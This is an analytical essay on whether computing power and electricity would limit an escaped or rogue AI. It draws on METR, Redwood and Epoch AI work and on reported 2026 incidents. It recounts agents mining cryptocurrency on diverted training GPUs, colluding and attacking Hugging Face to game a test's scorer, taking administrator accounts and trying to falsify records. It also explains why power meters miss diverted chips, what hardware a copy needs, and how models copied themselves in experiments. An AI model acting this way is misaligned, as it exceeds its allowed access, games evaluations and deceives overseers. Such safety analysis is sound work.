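# Energy and computing power as limits on an escaped AI

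## What an AI runs on, and why that might limit an escape

An escaped AI is an AI system that runs on its own, without human knowledge or permission, using its own copy of its weights on machines its developer does not control. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The file is easy to copy and can be sent over any network, but the hardware sits in a building, uses electricity and belongs to someone. One argument in AI safety is that, because of this difference, an escaped AI would either stay small for lack of machines or reveal itself, and that people could then switch it off.

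### Chips, memory and electricity

Running a model means multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor can do this slowly, while AI chips do a great many of these operations at the same time. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Most AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, a specialized fast memory that is the chip's most expensive component, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from the research group Epoch AI. The model's weights have to be in memory while it runs. If the model is too big for one chip's memory, its operator spreads it over several chips with fast links between them. The smallest machine that can host a large model therefore depends on memory at least as much as on speed.

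Training a model, which produces its weights, takes far more computation than inference, which is running the finished model, does for a single reply. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent frontier model at around 10^26 calculations and a single chatbot reply at around 10^14, a ratio of a trillion to one. An H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that has become the industry's standard for comparison, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that peak rate, which real workloads do not reach, one H100 would need about 1,600 years for the training run and a twentieth of a second for the reply.

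An AI that has a copy of its own weights doesn't need to repeat its training run, so it needs hardware only for inference, unless it wants to train a successor. But inference can also take a lot of computing power. The policy researcher Lennart Heim, interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, points out that ten times as many users working a model ten times as hard need close to a hundred times the computing power. An escaped AI's needs would likewise multiply with the number of copies and how hard each one works. Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, also use more computing power than people who chat. Ostrovsky notes that they take in larger inputs, spend more computation on them and write longer outputs.

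Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up chips of different makes by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how quickly capacity for AI agents is growing.

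Electricity is simpler to measure. A current AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt, about as much as a countertop microwave. A thousand kilowatts make a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). According to Epoch AI, 50 MW would power a small city such as Albany, New York, and 1,000 MW would power a mid-sized one such as San Diego.

A figure for a data center's power can mean any of three things, and confusing them can cause errors of a factor of two or more. Chip power is the rated power of the AI chips alone, which is 700 watts for an H100. IT power covers all the computers, including the ordinary processors and network equipment around the AI chips. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and the losses in distributing electricity, and is 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power. Epoch AI puts facility power at roughly twice chip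 power in its sales database, but uses a factor of 2.5 when it compares AI data centers with the peak demand of whole countries. An H100 therefore accounts for about 1.4 to 1.75 kilowatts of facility power, a little more than the average American household uses on average over a day.

### How much AI computing exists, and who owns it

In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. Its estimate for chips sold by the end of 2025 is about the same, presumably because chips take weeks or months to go from delivery to a working installation. Chipmakers seldom disclose exact sales, and most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in the sales database span a factor of about two. The database also covers only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, so it omits gaming cards and ordinary processors.

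The total will have risen a good deal since March. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 the growth was closer to sixfold. By the middle of 2026, all this computing used tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

A good part of it sits in very large sites. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centers, which it finds through news reports, satellite images and permits, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Another version of the same list has Epoch AI at 99 sites and 20.4 GW of facility power. These are capacities; average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of them. Which site is the largest depends on the unit:

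| Site | Owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle draws the most electricity but ranks third in computing power. Dividing the electricity column by the computing column gives about 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent there, against 0.8 to 0.85 at the other three. Once cooling and other overhead are included, a fair rule of thumb is one to two kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, so a megawatt runs between 500 and 1,000 of them. This rule will become outdated, because each new generation of chips needs less electricity for the same amount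 of computing. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020.

The largest AI data centers have grown faster than the industry as a whole. In September 2024, the largest was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the best public inventory, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power and had not yet mapped the rest.

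It is easier to determine who owns AI chips than where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting computing they rent abroad or chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records and domestic production instead of purchases, places 72 percent of the AI computing added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

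AI companies often don't own the computers they use. OpenAI could use 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies owned virtually all of it, and virtually all of Anthropic's. A typical large machine therefore has an owner, a tenant that runs models on it, and the tenant's customers. Any of them might notice something odd, or assume that someone else would. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns "a significant minority" of the world's AI computing to owners that are not large cloud companies, leading AI developers or Chinese customers.

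### Why computing power came to look governable

Compute governance is the idea of regulating AI through the chips and data centers it runs on. The standard statement of the idea is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. It compares the main inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing power) and argues that governments can best regulate AI through computing power, because it has four properties that the other two lack or have to a lesser degree.

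Computing power is detectable, because training a leading model takes a great many chips in one place or a few, and such places need buildings, cooling and a large supply of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that an owner can keep other people from using it. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another, whereas everyone can use a published algorithm at the same time. Computing power is quantifiable in a way that the quality of an idea is not, since an inspector can count chips, look up their speed and calculate a total. Several governments already attach legal duties to models whose training exceeded a set number of operations.

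The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, which has changed little since 2024, according to Epoch AI's primer. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest features. Nvidia's designs account for over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Huawei is the main exception, with a separate manufacturing chain and about 6 percent of the chips in 2025. The United States has used these chokepoints since October 2022 to restrict what China can buy, and the smuggling estimate above gives some idea of how much gets through despite the restrictions.

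Sastry and colleagues had companies and states in mind. Applying their reasoning to an escaped AI is a further step, but a natural one, because the contrast between inputs is sharper. The AI has its algorithm and the product of its training data in a single file, which can be copied easily, unlike the chips needed to run it. Heim says in the Scientific American interview that software firms have been used to growing ten or a hundred times over at short notice, but AI firms cannot, because chip factories and gas turbine makers will not expand on demand. If the richest companies have to wait for hardware, it seems reasonable to ask how an escaped AI would get any.

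The four properties come in degrees and are strongest for large amounts of computing power. A hall with 100,000 chips is much easier to detect than one server with eight H100s, which draws perhaps 11 to 14 kilowatts including its share of cooling.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for physical limits runs as follows.

1. To do great harm, an escaped AI needs far more computing power than it starts with.
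2. It cannot take that computing power from machines already running without someone noticing it or shutting it out.
3. It cannot build new capacity fast or quietly.
4. Large power draws give it away.
5. Once people have found it, they can cut it off.

Therefore physical limits keep an escaped AI small for long enough that people can stop it.

The first premise connects an AI's size with safety. If a few dozen chips were enough for a catastrophe, the AI could stay as small as the argument predicts and still cause one. No other premise can make up for this one if it is false. The amount of computing power it depends on also changes, because a given level of ability requires less as software and hardware improve.

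Premises 2 and 3 must both hold, because an AI can get more hardware only by using machines that exist or by adding to their number. Blocking one route achieves little if the other stays open. For the two premises to cover every route, "take" has to include renting machines with real money and receiving them from a willing human, as well as stealing them.

Both premises have a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the AI fails to get the machines, for example because a cloud company turns it away or a chip order never ships. In the weak version, it gets them and somebody notices. Noticing does not by itself take any machines away from the AI, so wherever the argument relies on the weak version, it also needs premise 5. Where the strong version holds, part of the conclusion would survive even if premise 5 were false. The AI could not grow, but people could not remove it either,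 so they would have to keep it contained indefinitely.

The argument depends least on premise 4, which names only one way of noticing an escaped AI. Other signs could also reveal it, such as an unpaid bill, a strange pattern of network traffic or a purchase that nobody in the company remembers approving. If electricity use revealed nothing, the argument would be weaker but might still hold. It would fail only if the other signs were also too weak or too slow to appear.

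Slow growth matters because it gives people time to stop the AI. Suppose the AI starts with computing power S, needs N to do great harm, and doubles its computing power every d days. It then reaches N after d × log₂(N/S) days, and the argument succeeds if people can find the AI and cut it off sooner than that. Premise 1 is about the ratio N/S, premises 2 and 3 are about d, and premises 4 and 5 are about the time people need.

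The time available grows with the logarithm of N/S, so it depends less on that ratio than on the doubling time, d. If N is a thousand times S, the AI has to double ten times; if N is a hundred thousand times S, it has to double about seventeen times. Making the ratio a hundred times larger therefore adds only two thirds to the time available, while making d a hundred times larger multiplies the time by a hundred. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, which is a doubling every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes five years. An AI that doubled its share of existing machines every day would need ten days. The formula would not apply to an AI that captured a single very large data center, because it would skip the doublings.

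## What counts as an escaped AI, and whose electricity it uses

The starting value S in that calculation depends on where the AI is when it stops doing what people want. An agent inside a large AI company works next to some of the biggest data centers in the world, while an AI that has just copied itself to a rented server has only that server. News coverage in 2026 used "going rogue" for both situations and for incidents where the model never left the computers its developer had assigned to it.

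### Four kinds of rogue activity

Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut wrote that the first two had already happened and that the other two were hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

This typology is based on what the AI does. An argument about chips and electricity also depends on where the model is running, because the AI chips that compute an agent's next command may be on a different continent from the server where that command takes effect.

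When an agent breaks into someone else's system, the model usually runs on computers outside that system, so the victim can lock the agent out but cannot stop the model from running. If the agent works for a customer over the internet, the chips belong to the developer or its cloud company, and the customer's fee covers the electricity. The customer can stop the agent, and so can the developer by closing the account. With an open-weight model, the person using it may supply the chips and the power, and may be the only one who can stop it.

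Breaking out means getting past the limits of a test environment, for example by reaching the internet when the testers meant to prevent it. The agent can then reach more systems, but its weights are usually still on the same chips, so the developer is still paying for the power and can still stop the job.

According to Fortune (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes an incident report, apparently on the same tests, about an agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to help get it approved. A human maintainer caught the code and rejected it. An agent can do all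 of this while its model stays on the chips the testers chose.

A rogue deployment inside the developer's own data centers gives the AI computing power that nobody meant it to have. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". An earlier post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, distinguished deployments inside the AI company's data center from those that run stolen weights on other hardware. Sourbut's "insider infiltration" is roughly the same as the internal kind. The developer pays for an internal deployment's electricity without knowing what it is used for. It can end the run at any time, but only if somebody knows that the run exists and can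 identify it among a great many other jobs.

A full escape requires a copy of the AI's weights to leave the developer's computers and run on a machine the developer doesn't control. That machine might belong to a cloud company that mistakes the AI for an ordinary customer, an organization the AI has broken into, or a person who wants to help it. To stop the copy, the developer has to persuade or compel whoever controls the copy or the machine. Researchers have had models copy themselves in controlled experiments, but an escape of this kind was still hypothetical in October 2026.

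| | Who owns the AI chips | Who pays for the power | Who can end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into other systems | The developer or its cloud company; with an open-weight model, often the user | The developer or the user | The developer, the cloud company or the user |
| Breaking out of a test environment | The developer or its cloud company | The developer, through its usual bills | The developer or its cloud company |
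| Rogue deployment inside the developer | The developer or its cloud company | The developer, without knowing it | The developer or its cloud company, once they know of it |
| Full escape | A cloud company, a hacked organization or a willing helper | Whoever owns or rents those machines | The owner or host of those machines |

How much each of the five premises matters depends heavily on the case. An AI that stays inside its developer doesn't need to buy chips or connect a new site to the grid, so premise 3 hardly matters. Neither does premise 4 if the machines would be running anyway. Premise 5 is at its strongest, because the people who want to stop the AI own or rent the hardware. The reverse is true after a full escape, because the AI has to find every chip it uses, and the people who most want to stop it can't turn off the hardware themselves.

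### Why a meter shows nothing when the chips are already busy

An electricity meter measures the total power drawn by the machines connected to it, but not what work they are doing. If an AI takes over n chips and each chip's power draw changes from p₀ to p₁ watts, the reading changes by n × (p₁ − p₀). If the chips were already working hard, p₀ and p₁ are almost equal, so the change is close to zero even when n is large. The match is not exact because some jobs load a chip more heavily than others, but legitimate jobs also cause such variation throughout the day.

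Suppose 1,000 H100s in a data center are all training a model, and an agent diverts 50 of them to its own project. Those 50 chips still draw about as much power as before, so the electricity bill is what the owner expected. But the training run has lost 5 percent of its chips and slows down accordingly, so the owner's loss is the extra time the training takes.

The use of idle chips is easier to detect in principle, because they draw more power when the AI starts using them. In a large data center, the increase may still be too small to notice. Starting up one idle server with eight H100s at Stargate Abilene would increase power use by less than 0.002% of the maximum that the computers there can draw.

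A company that rents cloud machines usually pays an hourly rate that includes electricity, so the cloud provider sees the power readings while the tenant knows what the jobs are supposed to be doing. If a reading looked odd, the provider's staff might be unable to tell whether the tenant had ordered the work.

Something like the example of the 50 chips has happened. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical paper on ROME, an agent model that its developers trained on Alibaba Cloud servers. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. During these attempts, the agent mined cryptocurrency with GPU capacity set aside for training. Its task prompts contained no instruction to do this, and the tasks did not require it. In another instance, the agent opened an unauthorized connection to an outside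 machine.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty network setting or an intruder. But the violations kept recurring, at irregular intervals and in several runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team then saw the agent starting those steps itself.

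*Let It Flow* reports that the first signal did not come from the training curves, the graphs developers use to track a model's progress, even though the mining was taking computing power away from training and making it more expensive. The paper doesn't give the number of chips or hours involved, so the diversion may have been too small to show up in the curves. The account also comes from the system's own developers.

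Mining cryptocurrency made the activity easier to detect, because a miner has to communicate with the outside world and its traffic has a recognizable pattern. An agent that used the same chips to run more agents, and kept their messages inside the building, would have given that firewall less to detect. ROME is a case of diverted capacity but not a rogue deployment, because the unauthorized job was mining software, not a set of agents. Once the cloud company and the training team understood what was happening, they could end it at any time.

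### METR's assessment of rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether agents could set up a rogue deployment at an AI company during the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR ran its own tests and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

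METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The evidence on both sides came largely from the agents' uneven abilities. They completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. METR also reports that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain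 long-term power.

The amounts of computing power at stake were small. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an explainer from a nonprofit that covers AI risk, the agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the human user they were working for, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from that user's casual oversight. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses found that an unnoticed deployment might have room for about one copy of an existing frontier model. Even if that copy needed a hundred H100-equivalents, that would be less than a hundredth of a percent of the 1.7 million available to OpenAI at the end of 2025. The researcher still expected a model that kept taking rogue actions at Anthropic to be caught within days, or at most weeks.

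The likely motive was also modest. Models usually work with limited computing power, and training rewards them for finishing their tasks anyway. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus searched the internet for someone offering a free model and used that instead. An agent like this is trying to get more computing power for the next hour's work rather than take over a data center, though it may take some of the same actions.

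Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that a rogue deployment inside the company can be substantially worse than an escape, because it might give the AI much more computing power and a chance to interfere with important work there. METR's finding adds a step, because an agent begins with one employee's access and needs other permissions to reach the rest of the company's computing power. Growth inside a company therefore depends mostly on acquiring permissions, and a single administrator's password can open a whole cluster of machines at once. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI protect the model weights separately, by requiring two people to approve access to them.

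METR's conclusion is limited by the terms of its pilot. The companies volunteered, could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, and could redact anything that was not public. METR says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgments. The finding also describes only the period METR assessed. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and OpenAI had a serious incident that July.

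### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized joint projects. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

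The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some of its tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR's investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Two models were involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do.

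Both models ran in OpenAI's research environment throughout the attack. OpenAI had ordered the runs and very probably paid for time on chips owned by one of its cloud providers. METR estimates that tens of thousands of agents were launched, so the 1,200 were a few percent of the total. Some agents were allowed to reason for much longer than OpenAI's public products allow. A meter at the data center would have shown the electricity use of the evaluation OpenAI had planned.

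The agents also used computers elsewhere, running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and taking over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. These computers executed scripts and passed data along while the models stayed where they were. Hugging Face and Modal's customer therefore supplied some of the computing for the attack but hardly any of the electricity, and neither could stop the agents from planning something else.

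OpenAI does not include a copy of the weights among the things it says the agents took out of its systems or downloaded from elsewhere. The agents did obtain credentials, some private data and four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face. Sourbut, who uses the incident as a running example, still listed full escape as hypothetical in October.

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation run, agents from another internal model went further into OpenAI's own systems. They gained administrator control of a cluster in its cloud environment, a kind of access that lets someone start new jobs. They also exposed a limited part of the infrastructure to potential internet traffic. OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face.

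By the definitions above, the July agents broke out and broke in. Whether they also formed a rogue deployment depends on whether "permission" applies to the run or to what the agent does with it. OpenAI had started these runs and knew about them, but it had not approved the attack. For questions about computing power, it is more useful to apply the term strictly, only to runs that nobody ordered. The agents of 19 July came close to meeting that stricter definition. Responders later shut down six pods (groups of software containers) that models had created, but OpenAI did not report in its timeline that a copy of a model was running in any of them. Sourbut's division into two real and two hypothetical types therefore seems right as of October 2026, though the internal case is much less remote than "hypothetical" suggests.

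OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The closest thing to a resource alarm came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded an internal software service and knocked it out. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

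The attack on Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July and was largely over before OpenAI knew about it. METR found that it wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face, which thought it was dealing with an ordinary intruder, disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

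An alert on 19 July about unusual requests involving identities and access rights finally set off the response. OpenAI stopped the evaluation soon afterwards. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Responders cut off the research environment's outgoing network traffic and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

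This fits METR's conclusion from the spring, in that an active investigation broke up the activity within days. But the investigation did not start until 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The agents also had not tried very hard to stay hidden. They looked for ways to falsify their own records, but OpenAI found little evidence that they meant to deceive human reviewers rather than just the automatic scorer. An AI hiding from people might have gained more time, or might have made the kind of blunder METR saw in its tests.

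Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the evaluation. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference of the main model involved. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

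## How much computing power an escaped AI needs

The first premise was that an escaped AI needs far more computing power than it starts with before it can do great harm. Whether that is true depends on which of three levels of computing power the harm requires. To survive, an escaped AI needs enough hardware to run one copy of itself. To act at scale, it needs enough to run tens of thousands of copies at once, roughly the workforce of a large company. To train a stronger successor, it needs enough for the training run and the experiments before it.

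### From weights to watts

The size of the weights sets the minimum memory an AI needs to run. If a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights file, and each takes up 4 bits, the weights total 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits per byte. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB. That is enough to hold the model and leave 140 GB of working memory for the text it is reading and writing. The eight chips draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, and the whole server draws about 10 kilowatts, not counting cooling.

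Real models are a little bigger than this arithmetic suggests. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a model page, lists Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about 555 GB. Four H200s, the H100's successor, have 564 GB in total, which leaves too little working memory. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, lists one server with eight chips for another trillion-parameter model in the family. So the example holds to within about 10 percent.

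Moonshot's newest models are almost three times as large. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone has been able to download since 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,400 GB, but the file is 1,561 GB because some parts of the model need more precision. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which run at a time. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), so about 104 billion parameters are used in each step. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

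Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI servers, works out which machines are big enough to run the model. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) adds a verified setup with H200s.

| Hardware | Total memory | Does Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) run? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 640 GB | No |
| 8 B200s (one server) | 1,536 GB | No, by about 25 GB |
| 8 B300s (one server) | 2,304 GB | Yes |
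| 16 H200s (two servers) | 2,256 GB | Yes |
| 32 H100s (four servers) | 2,560 GB | Yes, but very slowly |

The B300 is one of Nvidia's newest chips, and a server with eight of them draws perhaps 15 to 20 kilowatts including cooling, about as much as a dozen American homes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the model can "barely fit" on such a server, while Spheron calculates that it leaves 743 GB of memory free. Both can be true, because many long conversations at once can fill hundreds of gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for companies serving many customers, and an escaped AI could manage with fewer.

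K3 is also close to the best closed models of last summer. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5 against 73.0 for Sol. An AI of roughly that ability therefore needs one modern server to survive. Developers don't publish the sizes of closed models, so the strongest ones may need more, but a model five times as large as K3 would need only about five such servers per copy.

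### From one server to a thousand

A server can work on many requests at once, but the faster each has to run, the fewer it can handle. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, from a research firm that follows the chip industry, compares the choice to a bus and a race car: the bus moves more people in total, but each travels more slowly. vLLM got 370 tokens a second for a single user of K3 on 16 chips. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro, an update of the same size, on one server with eight B300s and gave it 64 requests at once. The server produced 2,073 tokens a second in total. Each request got about 32 tokens a second, or over 20 words, which is several times faster than most people read.

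One server can therefore run about 64 agents at a useful speed, though this figure could be several times too high or too low. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, which lets the server run more of them, but their long histories fill its working memory, which limits the number. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports a much higher rate on agentic coding work, 6,083 tokens a second per chip. That rate probably includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, so it doesn't directly give a number of agents.

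If a server runs 64 agents, each accounts for about 250 to 300 watts of its power. Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for the server in November 2026, or about $1,300 a day. That is 84 cents per agent per hour. This was the rate for spare capacity, which the provider can take back without notice.

The kind of chip matters a great deal for a model this large. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* finds that, at about 52 tokens a second per user, a B300 handles 5,944 tokens a second and an H200 only 70. Spheron reports that one installation on 32 H100s produced a total of 14 tokens a second across four simultaneous conversations. An escaped AI of K3's size that could get only older chips would keep running but get very little done. Older chips slow a smaller model much less. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* shows the trillion-parameter models running only two and a half times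 as fast on a B300 as on an H200. An AI limited to older chips might therefore do better by switching to a smaller model.

A thousand servers could run about 64,000 agents. They would draw 10 MW if they were the 10-kilowatt servers of the first example, or 15 to 20 MW with cooling if they were B300 servers. A B300's peak rate is a little over twice that of an H100, so the 8,000 chips in a thousand B300 servers amount to roughly 18,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1% of the world's stock in March 2026. The 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate during OpenAI's July test would have needed about 19 of these servers if they all worked at once and their models were as demanding as K3.

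The second level is thus about a thousand times the first, though still tiny beside what the industry owns.

### Experiments in self-replication

Besides having enough hardware, an escaped AI has to move its weights to the new machine and get them running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models could do this. The researchers, from the nonprofit Palisade Research, set up a target machine with a web application that had one deliberate weakness. In each run, one prompt told the agent to break into the target and install a working model there, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent, and no human helped after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

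The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are on their developers' computers, so the researchers had them install the largest of the Qwen models instead.

| Model | What it copied | AI chips the copy needs | Successes, not counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 2 H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
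| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 1 A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 1 A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 1 A100 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 0 of 47 |
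| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Some of these differences could be chance. The two best Qwen models had fewer than 50 runs each, so the gap between 19 and 33 percent doesn't establish that the smaller one is better. The jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much too large to be chance. The rates also leave out runs in which the model refused, which were 77 of 124 for the largest Qwen model.

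Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy to run. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but only 6 of those runs ended with a working copy. Setting up a large model on an unfamiliar machine is fiddly, and the newer models have improved most at this step.

The copies could also make copies. In one test, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the third copied itself to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. A single copy generally took 30 to 60 minutes. Renting one A100 costs one or two dollars an hour, and renting two H100s costs five to eight.

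A small model therefore needs only one or two chips to survive, less than the single server in the K3 example. But Air and colleagues list several reasons not to read their success rates as the chance of escape. The targets had none of the defenses a real company would have, such as intrusion detection, and they stored login details in ways that real applications rarely do. The prompt also told the agent which machine to attack. On the internet, an AI would first have to find a vulnerable machine with enough AI chips, which the researchers think would probably be the main obstacle.

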